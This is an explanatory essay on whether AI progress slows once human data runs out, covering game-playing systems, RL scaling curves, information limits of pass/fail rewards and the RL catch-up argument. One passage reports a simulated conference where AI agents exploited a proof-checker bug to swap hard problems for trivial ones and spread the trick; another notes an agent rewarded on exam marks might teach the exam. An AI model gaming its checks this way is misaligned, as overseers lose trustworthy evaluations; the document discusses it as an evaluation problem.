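People face this disadvantage too, since no one has ten years' experience of a technique invented last month. Forethought expects AI eventually to be much better than people at learning new paradigms, because thousands of copies could practise in parallel. Better learning methods would also reduce the disadvantage for every later technique. Once AI could learn a new idea from a small amount of material, the lack of literature on it would no longer matter.

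A reader raised a more serious problem in a comment on the essay. Research taste, the ability to tell which experiments are worth running, has to keep up with a changing field. If that requires learning from little data, AI research may be unable to accelerate by itself until AI learns about as efficiently as people do. The missing literature would then delay the start of this acceleration as well as lengthen each step. Tom Reed has a similar doubt. He told Transformer that even a very good automated researcher would probably be less good at inventing new paradigms.

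Genewein and colleagues describe a deeper version of this worry, which they call the abstraction barrier. Current models learn concepts such as force and causality from people who had already worked them out. They suggest that a model trained on an equally large amount of text from before Newton would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. If AI trained on human data can only recombine human concepts, going further may require forming new ones from raw observations and testing them in the physical world. The speed of experiments could then limit progress.

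Nobody has shown that this barrier exists. The same report mentions AI-generated proofs of difficult mathematical results that go beyond anything in the human literature. Its authors would probably answer that people had already defined the problems and most of the concepts. They also point out that large groups of AI systems might surpass human organisations even if no single system got past the barrier.

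### Would progress still accelerate?

Forethought claims that progress would slow once but still accelerate. This depends on the ceiling and the paradigm tax making every step beyond human level harder by about the same factor. In the essay's example, steps that would have taken four months and one month instead take six months and one and a half months.

The table shows how long three steps would take if the length of each were multiplied by a handicap. Without the handicap, they would take 12, 6 and 3 months.

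| Handicap at each step | First step | Second step | Third step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 21 months |
| Constant: 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 18 months | 9 months | 4.5 months | 31.5 months |
| Growing by half: 1.5, 2.25, 3.4 | 18 months | 13.5 months | 10.1 months | 41.6 months |
| Doubling: 2, 4, 8 | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months | 72 months |

The arithmetic supports Forethought. Progress keeps accelerating even if the handicap grows, as long as it grows by a smaller factor than the steps would otherwise shorten by. Here each step would have taken half as long as the last, so acceleration stops only if the handicap at least doubles with each step. In Forethought's example, it would have to quadruple.

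A gentler acceleration leaves less room for error. If the steps would have taken 12, 10 and 8.3 months, a handicap that grows by 20% at each step is enough to cancel the acceleration. The argument is therefore most secure for people who already expect a very fast intelligence explosion.

Even a constant handicap may not look like a slowdown on a chart. In the steep example, the step before the ceiling takes 24 months and the next takes 18 instead of 12, so progress still speeds up, but by less than it would have without the handicap. In the gentle example, the step before the ceiling takes 14.4 months and the next takes 18, so progress does slow down before speeding up again.

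Forethought supports its assumption by arguing that once AI is above the ceiling, it has no better human data to draw on at any step, so the lack of it shouldn't hurt later steps more than earlier ones. This is reasonable but incomplete, because the handicap also depends on how well the replacements for human data work, and they could become less effective as AI improves. Human experts can still help at first, for instance by writing tests and building environments, but their help will become less useful as AI moves further ahead. The handicap therefore probably grows for a while, even if it later levels off.

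Checking is the most important of these replacements. Song and colleagues had some models solve problems and others check the answers. The gain from checking shrank as the solver improved and grew as the checker improved, when the other model stayed the same. The handicap will therefore stay roughly constant only if checking improves along with solving. That seems likely in mathematics, where a program can check a formal proof however capable the prover was. It is much less certain for research plans or business decisions, where a wrong judgment may take years to show.

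This is close to what Genewein and colleagues call the evaluation problem, which they think could make self-improvement stall. They describe a simulated conference at which AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others quickly adopted the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they could not stop the cheating. Training a model on the resulting "solutions" would have taught it to exploit the bug. Stronger solvers are also better at finding such flaws, so the handicap could grow. AI could help design and monitor the tests, but Genewein and colleagues think that how to reliably evaluate general ability above human level is an unsolved problem.

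The same report warns that research gets harder as a field matures. It cites an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. More computing power and better algorithms could provide 18 times as many AI researchers in little more than a year, at the same cost, though they would still have to wait for experiments. A forecast that each step will be quicker than the last should already allow for ideas becoming harder to find, so the handicap should include only the extra difficulty of working without human data.

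Forethought estimates that data problems, including both the ceiling and the paradigm tax, are unlikely to more than double the length of an intelligence explosion. This is the author's judgment and is not based on an experiment or calculation. A doubling would still be substantial. Forethought roughly estimates that AI labour would make overall AI progress about twice as fast at parity, so a twofold slowdown at that point would cancel the initial gain.

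The estimate also leaves out delays before parity and any shortage of computation. Forethought thinks data shortages could significantly postpone the automation of AI research if RL generalises poorly, because developers might then have to build practice material for nearly every part of a researcher's job. Computation could be a limit because some algorithmic advances may help only in ever larger training runs. Forethought accepts that this alone could very plausibly stop progress from accelerating.

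## What game-playing systems showed about human examples

Games provide the cleanest evidence on these questions because researchers have trained programs to play the same game with and without human examples and compared the results. The main experiments date from 2016 to 2022.

### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo, built by DeepMind, was the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how its training began with imitation. DeepMind trained a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict a strong player's next move. It was right 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. The network then played against past versions of itself, and further training made it more likely to choose moves that had led to wins. It then beat the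 version trained only by imitation in more than 80% of games.

There were already too few human games to train one part of AlphaGo, a second network that estimated who was winning. When the researchers trained it on human games, it memorised how those games had ended. Its average squared error was 0.19 on positions from the training games and 0.37 on new ones. When they instead used 30 million positions, each from a different game that the program had played against itself, both errors were about 0.23.

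Imitation stayed useful in AlphaGo's search, which chooses moves by looking ahead. The search worked better when the imitation network suggested which moves to examine than when the RL network did, even though the RL network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people pick a varied set of promising moves, while RL concentrates on the single best one.

AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, used no human games at all. In Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues' *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the program starts with random moves. In each position, its network gives every legal move a probability p and estimates the likely winner, v. A search through 1,600 simulated continuations then produces better move probabilities, π. The program plays the game out using the search's choices and records the result, z, as +1 or −1. Apart from a small penalty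 on large weights, training minimises:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π·log p

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner, and the second penalises giving low probability to moves the search ranked highly. A better network makes the next search stronger, so the network always trains on move choices somewhat better than its own.

For comparison, the researchers trained a network of the same design on human games, using nearly the same formula but replacing the search's preferences with the move a person had played. The human-trained player was stronger at first. The self-taught one overtook it within 24 hours and finished far ahead, although it remained worse at predicting professionals' moves. The search improved along with the network, while the human games stayed the same quality throughout training.

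After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and after 72 hours it won a match against it 100–0. A larger version trained for 40 days and reached an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee. A 200-point lead on this scale means winning about 75% of games. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) attribute the program's strength to its freedom from the limits of human knowledge. But much of its lead over AlphaGo Lee came from a better network design. When the researchers trained the old and new designs on identical data, the new one was about 1,200 points stronger.

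AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison. It used the same design and self-play method as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept some hand-built features. It beat top professionals 60–0 online and reached 4,858 Elo, but lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. Starting from human games therefore did not lead to a higher final level of play, though the other differences between the two programs make it hard to say whether it did any harm.

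### Progress around human level

Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero's learning "progressed smoothly throughout training", and they describe no stall near the level of the best professionals. The gains per day did shrink. The smaller version went from random play to surpassing AlphaGo Lee in a day and a half, while the larger one was only about 1,450 Elo points above AlphaGo Lee after 40 days. However, the second day of training doubles a program's total experience, while the fortieth adds less than 3%. If strength rises by the same amount with every doubling of experience, daily gains will shrink regardless of where human level is.

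*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this relationship in Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 models with AlphaZero, a more general successor to AlphaGo Zero, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo points, so a player with twice its opponent's computation won about two-thirds of the time. Performance rose smoothly and levelled off only at perfect play. Jones had wondered whether it would show sudden "spikes" when a model found some key insight, but none appeared.

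Each step up in board size multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven, but the slope stayed the same. In the equation from Ho and colleagues, this means that k, the return on computation, stayed constant. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) summarises later work that found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago. Jones also found that ten times more training could replace about 15 times more search during play. This is encouraging for methods that train a model on the results of its own longer thinking.

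These results are good evidence that human level is not a barrier in itself. They are much weaker evidence about what happens when human data runs out, because AlphaGo Zero and the Hex programs never had any. The forecast is about a system that improves quickly by imitating humans and then has to keep improving without human data. AlphaGo and AlphaGo Master both made this switch and kept improving, but we can't tell from the strength of the finished programs whether they improved more slowly after it.

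A bend at human level might also be hard to see because a program can learn skills in a different order from people. Ladders, a type of capturing sequence, are among the first things beginners learn in Go, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

### StarCraft and the problem of finding anything that works

StarCraft II is a video game in which players build an economy and an army in real time. They choose from roughly 10^26 possible actions at each step and learn the result only after thousands of steps. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the level of the best players, but it needed human examples to get there. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained it to imitate 971,000 games by people in the top 22% of players (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). Imitation alone placed it above 84% of ranked players. After 44 days of reinforcement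 learning against a league of other AI players, it was above 99.8%.

The researchers also tested simpler versions on one map, with limited training, to find out how much the human games mattered.

| Use of human games | Elo rating in the test |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then RL | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

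The version trained without human games was worse than the game's own "very easy" computer opponent, which scored 418. To explain why, Vinyals and colleagues describe a program that has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds aircraft and uses them badly, it loses more often, so it learns to avoid them. It is then very unlikely to stumble on the long sequence of actions that would make aircraft worthwhile. More training might have helped, but it would not have removed this problem.

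RL after imitation added only 84 points by itself for AlphaStar. The larger gains came from continuing to use human games during RL to guide which strategies it tried. AlphaStar therefore still relied on human data after it had become better than nearly all the people who supplied that data. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 reached a professional standard without this kind of imitation, but experts had designed its rewards by hand.

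This complicates the idea that the quality of human examples limits how well a model can play. An example worse than the model's own play can still be useful if it shows the model something it would never have tried. But human examples can't show strategies that nobody has found, and searching for those may be as hopeless as AlphaStar's search was without any examples.

### Diplomacy and the need for partners

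Go, Hex and one-on-one StarCraft each have two players with directly opposed interests. In principle, the right kind of self-play in such games converges on a strategy that, if the game is balanced, doesn't lose on average to any opponent. This guarantee doesn't extend to games that require cooperation.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, tested both situations with one training method. Diplomacy is a game of conquest on a map of Europe, normally for seven players, who have to form temporary alliances. In the no-press form, they can communicate only through their moves. The researchers' program, DORA, learned entirely by self-play. In a two-player version, it averaged 78% against top human players, after an adjustment for luck.

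In the seven-player game, the researchers put one DORA among six copies of SearchBot, a program trained on human games. A player as good as the other six would score one-seventh, or 14.3%, and DORA scored 11%. But a single SearchBot among six DORAs scored only 1.1%. Even two versions of DORA trained separately by the same method scored only 3% to 8% against each other. DORA played well by its own conventions, but other players did not share them. For instance, an attack in Diplomacy often needs an ally's support, and it fails if the ally expects a different attack.

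The same method did much better when it started from human games and kept taking its candidate moves from a network that imitated people. It scored 36% among six SearchBots. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, then built human behaviour into self-play itself. Their program, Diplodocus, models each player as trying to maximise:

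u − λ·D(π, τ)

Here u is the player's expected score, π is how the player chooses moves, τ is a prediction of how a person would choose them, and D measures the difference between π and τ. If λ is zero, this is ordinary self-play, and if λ is very large, it is imitation. The program models the other players with a mixture of λ values and uses a low λ for itself, so it predicts humanlike moves from them while playing better than they do.

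The researchers entered two versions in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one program and six humans. The two versions had the best average scores of all participants who played more than two games.

Bakhtin and colleagues argue that self-play alone could fail at cooperation with people even with infinite computation. For example, programs that invented a language among themselves would almost certainly not arrive at English. In Diplomacy, human games provide information about how the program's partners behave, which no amount of skill can replace. Much ordinary work, such as teaching or negotiating a contract, also requires such information. Some kinds of work can therefore never move entirely beyond human data, but this is not a reason to expect a slowdown at human level, since language models have already learned a lot about people and can learn more by working with them.

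### The "era of experience"

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, extend the lesson of AlphaGo Zero to AI in general. They divide the recent history of AI into an era of simulation, when programs mastered games by reinforcement learning, and an era of human data, when language models gained breadth by imitation but lost the ability to discover things for themselves. In the coming era, they argue, AI agents will learn mostly from the results of their own actions, and there will eventually be far more of this experience than human data.

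Silver and Sutton's case rests partly on the shortage of good human data in mathematics, coding and science. They wrote in 2025 that progress from imitation alone was "demonstrably slowing". That claim is harder to defend now that OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling faster. They also argue that, even without a shortage, a model can't learn a strategy that an expert fails to appreciate if the expert scores its proposals before anyone tries them. They therefore want rewards to measure the consequences of trying a proposal. For example, someone who eats a cake can report whether it was tasty, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

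AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving system, has been cited as an early example of training that moves beyond human-derived data. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the game-playing agents "did not leap the gap" to open-ended problems with many unclear rewards. People gave AlphaGo Zero the exact rules of Go, which let it simulate any sequence of moves and score the final position without error. Formal mathematics comes close to providing such exact rules and error-free scoring, but most work doesn't.

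For tasks without a clear winner, the essay proposes using the world's many measurable results, such as profits, exam marks and heart rates, as rewards. A system could combine these according to what a user wants, and adjust the combination when the user is dissatisfied. This is plausible for a fitness coach. But an agent rewarded for a language student's exam marks may learn to teach the exam instead of the language, and the user may not notice. Other results have too many causes to be good rewards. The essay suggests measuring carbon dioxide to reward an agent that works on global warming, but it would be very hard to tell how much of any change the agent caused.

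Another advantage of self-play is that the opponent is always about as good as the learner. In other kinds of training, someone has to keep setting tasks of the right difficulty, and researchers are trying to give that job to AI. In *SIMA 2* (2025), a Gemini model sets tasks for an agent in virtual worlds. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) reports that agents trained on self-generated tasks in simulated environments came close to those trained on human-written ones. *SCOPE* (2026) extends the approach to questions with no single right answer, and finds that improvement stopped after the first round unless the task-setter also kept learning. These results are promising, but *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) finds that most such research is still in fields where answers are easy to check.

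Speed may be the hardest difference between games and real-world tasks to overcome. AlphaGo Zero's longer run produced 29 million games in 40 days, or about eight every second, and each ended with a definite result, while a clinical trial can take years to produce one. Silver and Sutton themselves say that the time needed to act in the physical world and observe the consequences may be "a natural brake" on AI self-improvement.

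## How reinforcement learning scales in language models

The Hex experiments produced smooth curves of playing strength against computation, and researchers now draw similar curves for RL in language models. The horizontal axis is the computation used for RL, usually on a logarithmic scale. The vertical axis is typically the pass rate, the share of attempts that are correct on problems kept out of training. The slope shows how much the pass rate rises with each tenfold increase in computation.

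In a common version of reinforcement learning, the model writes 16 answers to the same problem, and a program gives each answer 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. The program then subtracts the average from each score. If four answers pass, each of them scores +0.75 and each failed answer scores −0.25. These scores determine how strongly training reinforces or discourages each answer. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

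### Straight lines and S-curves

If the curve is a straight line, each tenfold increase in RL computation adds the same number of points. If it is S-shaped, the gains eventually shrink and the model approaches a ceiling. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested both shapes on Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion weights. They fitted both curves to the first 200 steps of training, and both matched almost perfectly. They then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the computation. A model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted.

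The S-curve comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. Their formula for the pass rate R after an amount of computation C is:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the pass rate before RL, A is the ceiling, M is the amount of computation at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, M is 10,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) and B is 1. The pass rate is 24% after 1,000 GPU-hours, 40% after 10,000 and 56% after 100,000. These three results form a nearly straight line when computation is plotted on a logarithmic scale, but the next tenfold increase adds only about 3 percentage points.

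Khatri and colleagues ran RL experiments totaling more than 400,000 GPU-hours. In the largest, they trained a model with 8 billion weights for 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. RL can therefore be about as predictable as pretraining, at least on problems like those in the training set.

The ceiling depended on the training setup. Doing the model's final calculation at higher numerical precision raised it from 52% to 61%. Allowing answers of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early gains but raised the ceiling. A much larger model outperformed the smaller one with a sixth of the smaller one's RL computation. Many other popular adjustments changed how fast a model approached its ceiling but had little effect on the ceiling itself.

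A plateau in one of these experiments is weak evidence that RL in general is reaching its limits. The researchers held the model fixed and trained it repeatedly on the same set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, while a lab can switch to a larger model or harder problems. But to keep progressing this way, a lab would have to keep making such improvements, and more computation alone would not be enough.

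The choice of scale for measuring performance matters here too. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents in two video-game environments and found that the games' own scores did not rise smoothly with computation. They then converted the scores to Elo ratings by treating each game level as a contest that the higher-scoring agent won. Each tenfold increase in computation added 220 to 240 Elo points, and small experiments predicted the results of experiments up to 100 times larger. Zheng and colleagues still doubt that every environment has such a scaling law. In one of the two games, the best model size did not always increase with computation.

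### How pretraining affects the slope

The gains from RL also depend on the model a lab starts with. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this in chess, where it was practical to vary both stages of training. They pretrained models with between 5 million and 1 billion weights on human games, and taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. They then used RL on chess puzzles, rewarding the models only when every move matched the solution.

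Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, models with lower pretraining loss reliably played better after the same amount of RL. At the highest amount, ranking the models by pretraining loss gave almost the same order as ranking them by play, with a correlation of 0.99. Models trained on more human games also improved more with each tenfold increase in RL. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model with 1 billion weights, pretrained on between 10 and 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text.

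These models are tiny by commercial standards, but the result matters for the forecast. If a shortage of human text held back pretraining, RL would probably become less productive too, so a lab could not escape the shortage just by moving its chips to RL. By the same reasoning, the recent improvement in pretraining should be making RL more productive.

The best share of computation for RL also grew as total computation increased, rising from 5% to 32% for the model with 20 million weights. When total computation was small, more RL could not make up for weak pretraining.

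### How little a pass or fail reveals

In an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord gives a reason to expect RL to be inefficient. He measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. A model can learn at most roughly 16 bits from each token in pretraining, which is the information needed to pick one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000. Once the model can predict text well, the next token is less surprising and carries about 3 bits.

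In RL, the model may write thousands of tokens before it receives a single pass or fail. If its chance of passing is p, the result carries this many bits on average:

H = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

The average information in a pass/fail result peaks at 1 bit, when the model's probability of passing, p, is 50%. It falls to 0.47 bits when p is 10% or 90%, and to 0.08 bits when p is 1% or 99%. A model therefore learns little from tasks it nearly always fails or nearly always passes. The latter is a problem for developers who want to raise reliability from 99% to 99.9%.

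The first version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME, an American school mathematics competition. At no more than one bit of information per problem, that is less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. Ord guesses that an attempt at a software task that takes a person an hour or two uses about a million tokens. On these figures, pretraining provides between 30,000 and 3 million times as much information per token as RL.

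Ord cautions that these are upper limits, and that a model may learn less from either method. He also notes that partial marks can carry more than one bit, and that the information differs in value. A model can always use the fact that it failed a task, but it may have little use for the exact wording of a stranger's comment online.

A reader of Ord's work raised a more basic objection. If RL always needs 10,000 times as much computation as pretraining to learn the same amount, its curve on a logarithmic axis moves to the right but keeps the same slope. The slope becomes shallower only if the information per token falls during training, which happens when answers get longer. In one of DeepSeek's experiments, the average answer grew from 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 training steps. With steady growth like this, ten times as many steps take about 100 times as much computation, which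 could halve the slope. Developers could avoid some of this flattening by keeping answers short.

Ord thinks the shortage of information reduces breadth more than depth. Pretraining on the whole internet taught models thousands of skills that developers hadn't targeted, while RL mainly improves the skills they choose to train. Cheng and colleagues' results partly support this. They found that RL on mathematics consistently improved mathematics but had varied effects on other tasks. When Qwen and Google's Gemma were trained on the same problems, one improved and the other got worse on many of those other tasks.

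### Exchange rates between RL, thinking time and pretraining

Some of the apparent gain from RL comes from inference scaling, which improves a model's results by using more computation on each answer. OpenAI's launch of o1 included two charts of its AIME scores, one showing the effect of more RL compute and the other the effect of more inference compute. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares their slopes. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, roughly half as much. At that rate, RL compute would have to grow 10,000-fold to match a hundredfold increase in inference compute.

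A later OpenAI chart is consistent with this. The AIME score rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL across o1 and o3. The last tenfold increase, from o1 to o3, improved results about as much as letting o1 use three times as many tokens.

Ord uses estimates that a hundredfold increase in pretraining improves a model about as much as a thousandfold increase in inference. Getting the same improvement by scaling RL would take a millionfold increase. OpenAI used about 100 times more pretraining for each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 than for the one before, so matching one of those steps would take about a million times more RL.

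| Increase in pretraining | Inference needed for the same gain | RL needed for the same gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | about 30 times | about 1,000 times |
| 100 times | about 1,000 times | about 1,000,000 times |

The last column is very sensitive to the estimates used to calculate it. In Hex, ten times more training replaced about 15 times more search, so a hundredfold increase would replace 225 times more search. Squaring that gives about 50,000 times more RL, a twentieth of Ord's figure. The reader who raised the objection about slopes also expected RL to scale better than it had so far. Labs had increased RL computation much faster than they had improved the training problems, and the reader thought better problems would make later increases more productive. By the reader's estimate, matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining would take between 1,000 and 10,000 times more RL.

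Ord also argues that most of the gain from reasoning models comes from their longer answers. The evidence is a comparison of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably built from it. When their answers were the same length, the reasoning model was only somewhat better. But RL had also taught it to make good use of about 30 times as many tokens, which improved its performance much more. At the rate on OpenAI's chart, 30 times as many tokens would add about 44 percentage points.

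A company pays for RL once, but it pays for longer answers every time someone uses the model. In the discussion of the essay, Ord estimated that only about a fifth of future gains would come from RL at a fixed answer length, and the rest from longer answers. He doubted that many consumers would pay for the longer answers, since a thousandfold increase in thinking would raise the price of a subscription from about a dollar a day to about a thousand dollars a day.

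Critics replied that the exchange rates apply only where both curves are still rising. An older model eventually stops improving however long it thinks. One forecaster pointed out that in METR's tests GPT-4o levelled off at a time horizon of about ten minutes, while GPT-5 exceeded two hours. No practical amount of thinking would have let GPT-4o match GPT-5, so there is no exchange rate for the harder tasks. GPT-5 had other advantages besides more RL, but the objection is still strong because progress matters most on those tasks.

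Ord agreed that RL lets models use longer answers, but argued that companies still have to pay for those answers to get most of the benefit. His critics expected customers to pay more for models that could do longer and more valuable work, and each new ability to become cheaper soon after it appeared. It seems misleading to credit most of the gain to longer answers when a model needs RL to use them well. Separating the effects of RL and longer answers is more useful for predicting costs than for predicting what models will be able to do.

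### Whether RL adds abilities

RL can reward a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces one. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof that a common family of RL methods cannot make progress when the starting model never gets a problem right. This raises the possibility that RL only makes existing abilities more reliable. Its gains would then be limited by the pretrained model, and so largely by human data.

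To test this, researchers compare a model before and after RL by letting both try each problem many times. The usual measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024. Testing with a large number of attempts, k, can therefore detect abilities that the model almost never shows.

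Cheng and colleagues found that RL can either widen or narrow the range of problems a model can solve. Most often, particularly in mathematics, RL raised the score on a single attempt but lowered it over 1,024 attempts. But on BoxNet, a task that was very difficult for the starting model, RL on mathematics raised both of Qwen's scores, from 3.8% to 9.9% on a single attempt and from 34% to 51% over 1,024.

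The model answered 240 questions 16 times each before and after RL. After RL, it used fewer strategies per question, 2.7 on average instead of 3.2, but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that was absent from its 16 earlier answers to the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 answers before RL compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 answers after RL used a faster search.

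This does not prove that RL created those strategies. A strategy that the starting model used 2% of the time would have a 72% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that RL could produce both the widening and the narrowing just by changing how often a model uses strategies it already has.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) began the dispute by comparing models before and after RL in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a starting model with 32 billion weights led by about 9% at 128 attempts. The researchers also checked by hand that the starting models' success wasn't mainly lucky guessing. For 24 of the 25 hardest problems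 that the starting model solved on a test of school mathematics, at least one correct answer came from sound reasoning.

Yue and colleagues concluded that the RL methods of the time did not create new ways of reasoning. Training a model on a stronger model's answers did extend the range of problems it could solve. They suggested that more training and better exploration might help RL do the same.

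Liu, Diao and colleagues tried longer training in *ProRL*, a project at the chip company NVIDIA. According to Khatri and colleagues, they trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours. *ProRL* reports that the trained model learned strategies that the starting model did not produce even with extensive sampling.

NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* (2025) reports that after thousands of steps of reinforcement learning, the model stopped improving or got worse. More of the same training moved its average mathematics score from 61.69 to 62.08 and then back to 62.02. When the researchers gave the model 512 attempts at each problem instead of 16, the score reached 62.85, a small improvement for 32 times as many attempts. More attempts make it more likely that the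 model will produce a rare success, which training can then reinforce.

Newer experiments help explain why the results differ. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after RL. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. On harder material, RL seems to raise the probability of less likely answers. Shen and colleagues found that on easy chess puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes brought a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves.

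If a model never solves a problem, a teacher can help it to a first success. The method in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) does this by giving the model a little guidance on problems just beyond its reach. Once some attempts succeed, RL can reinforce the new reasoning. The method raised pass@256 more consistently than ordinary RL. AlphaStar used human games in a similar way, but above human level the guidance would have to come from AI.

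The distinction between giving a model a new ability and eliciting one it already has also matters less in long tasks. Suppose a project has ten stages, all of which must succeed. A model that completes each stage 10% of the time will finish one project in ten billion. If RL raises its success rate to 90% per stage, it will finish 35% of them. RL has then given the model a practical ability to finish the project, even though it could already complete each stage some of the time.

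Nearly all these experiments used small or medium-sized open models and far less RL than the leading labs use. They show that RL often concentrates on what a model can already do, and that long training can stall without enough successful new attempts. They don't show that pretraining sets a fixed limit, especially if a lab keeps changing the problems and helps the model with the hardest ones.

### The catch-up argument

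Even if reinforcement learning (RL) keeps working, the computation used for it cannot keep growing as fast as it did at first. Khatri and colleagues report that RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used only 3.75% as much computation as its pretraining. xAI later increased RL computation about as sharply from Grok 3 to Grok 4 as OpenAI had from o1 to o3.

These increases added little to total training computation because RL started so small. In Ord's illustration, the tenfold increase from o1 to o3 raises the total from 1.01 times the pretraining amount to 1.1 times. Once RL matches pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that RL computation had matched pretraining for Grok 4 by July 2025. In November 2025, Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to that level. He expected perhaps one or two more jumps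 in reasoning before RL could no longer be scaled up with so little added computation.

The timing is easy to work out. Suppose RL starts at 1% of a lab's total training computation, the total grows fourfold a year, and RL grows a hundredfold a year. RL's share then grows 25-fold a year:

share after t years = 1% × 25^t

RL's share of the budget reaches 50% when 25^t = 50, which takes about 1.2 years. By then RL has grown about 270-fold and the total budget only about fivefold. RL would use the entire budget less than three months later, after which it could no longer grow faster than the total.

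The share at which a lab stops makes little difference, because RL passes 20% after 0.9 years and 90% after 1.4. The starting point and the growth rate matter more. RL takes 1.9 years to reach half the total if it starts at 0.1%, and 4.3 years if it starts at 1% but grows only tenfold a year.

The effect on progress depends on how well RL scales compared with pretraining. In the example below, each tenfold increase in pretraining adds 10 points to a capability index. The rows use Ord's exchange rate and the two ends of the more optimistic range.

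| RL needed to match 100 times more pretraining | Before RL | While RL catches up | Afterwards | Fall in pace after catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 times | 6.0 points a year | 10.2 points a year | 8.0 points a year | 22% |
| 10,000 times | 6.0 points a year | 13.6 points a year | 9.0 points a year | 33% |
| 1,000 times | 6.0 points a year | 16.9 points a year | 10.0 points a year | 41% |

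Progress slows in every row but stays faster than before RL, because both kinds of training are now growing fourfold a year. The slowdown is larger when RL works better, so someone who thinks RL was responsible for most recent progress should expect a sharper slowdown when RL's share of training stops rising than someone who agrees with Ord that RL scales badly.

The example leaves out longer answers and better methods. Longer answers gave a separate boost, but they may also become too expensive to extend at the same rate. A lab that gets twice as much from each GPU-hour, or builds much better practice problems, can keep improving quickly after RL's share has stopped growing. More productive pretraining would also help, if the chess results hold for larger models. Any of these could hide or cancel the slowdown.

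If a lab used 1% of its training computation for RL in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, and then followed the hundredfold path, RL's share would have reached half around the end of 2025. Grok 4's chart suggests that xAI reached that share several months sooner. The catch-up argument implies a slower pace for the other leading labs from some time in 2026.

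## Changes of slope in published capability measures since 2024

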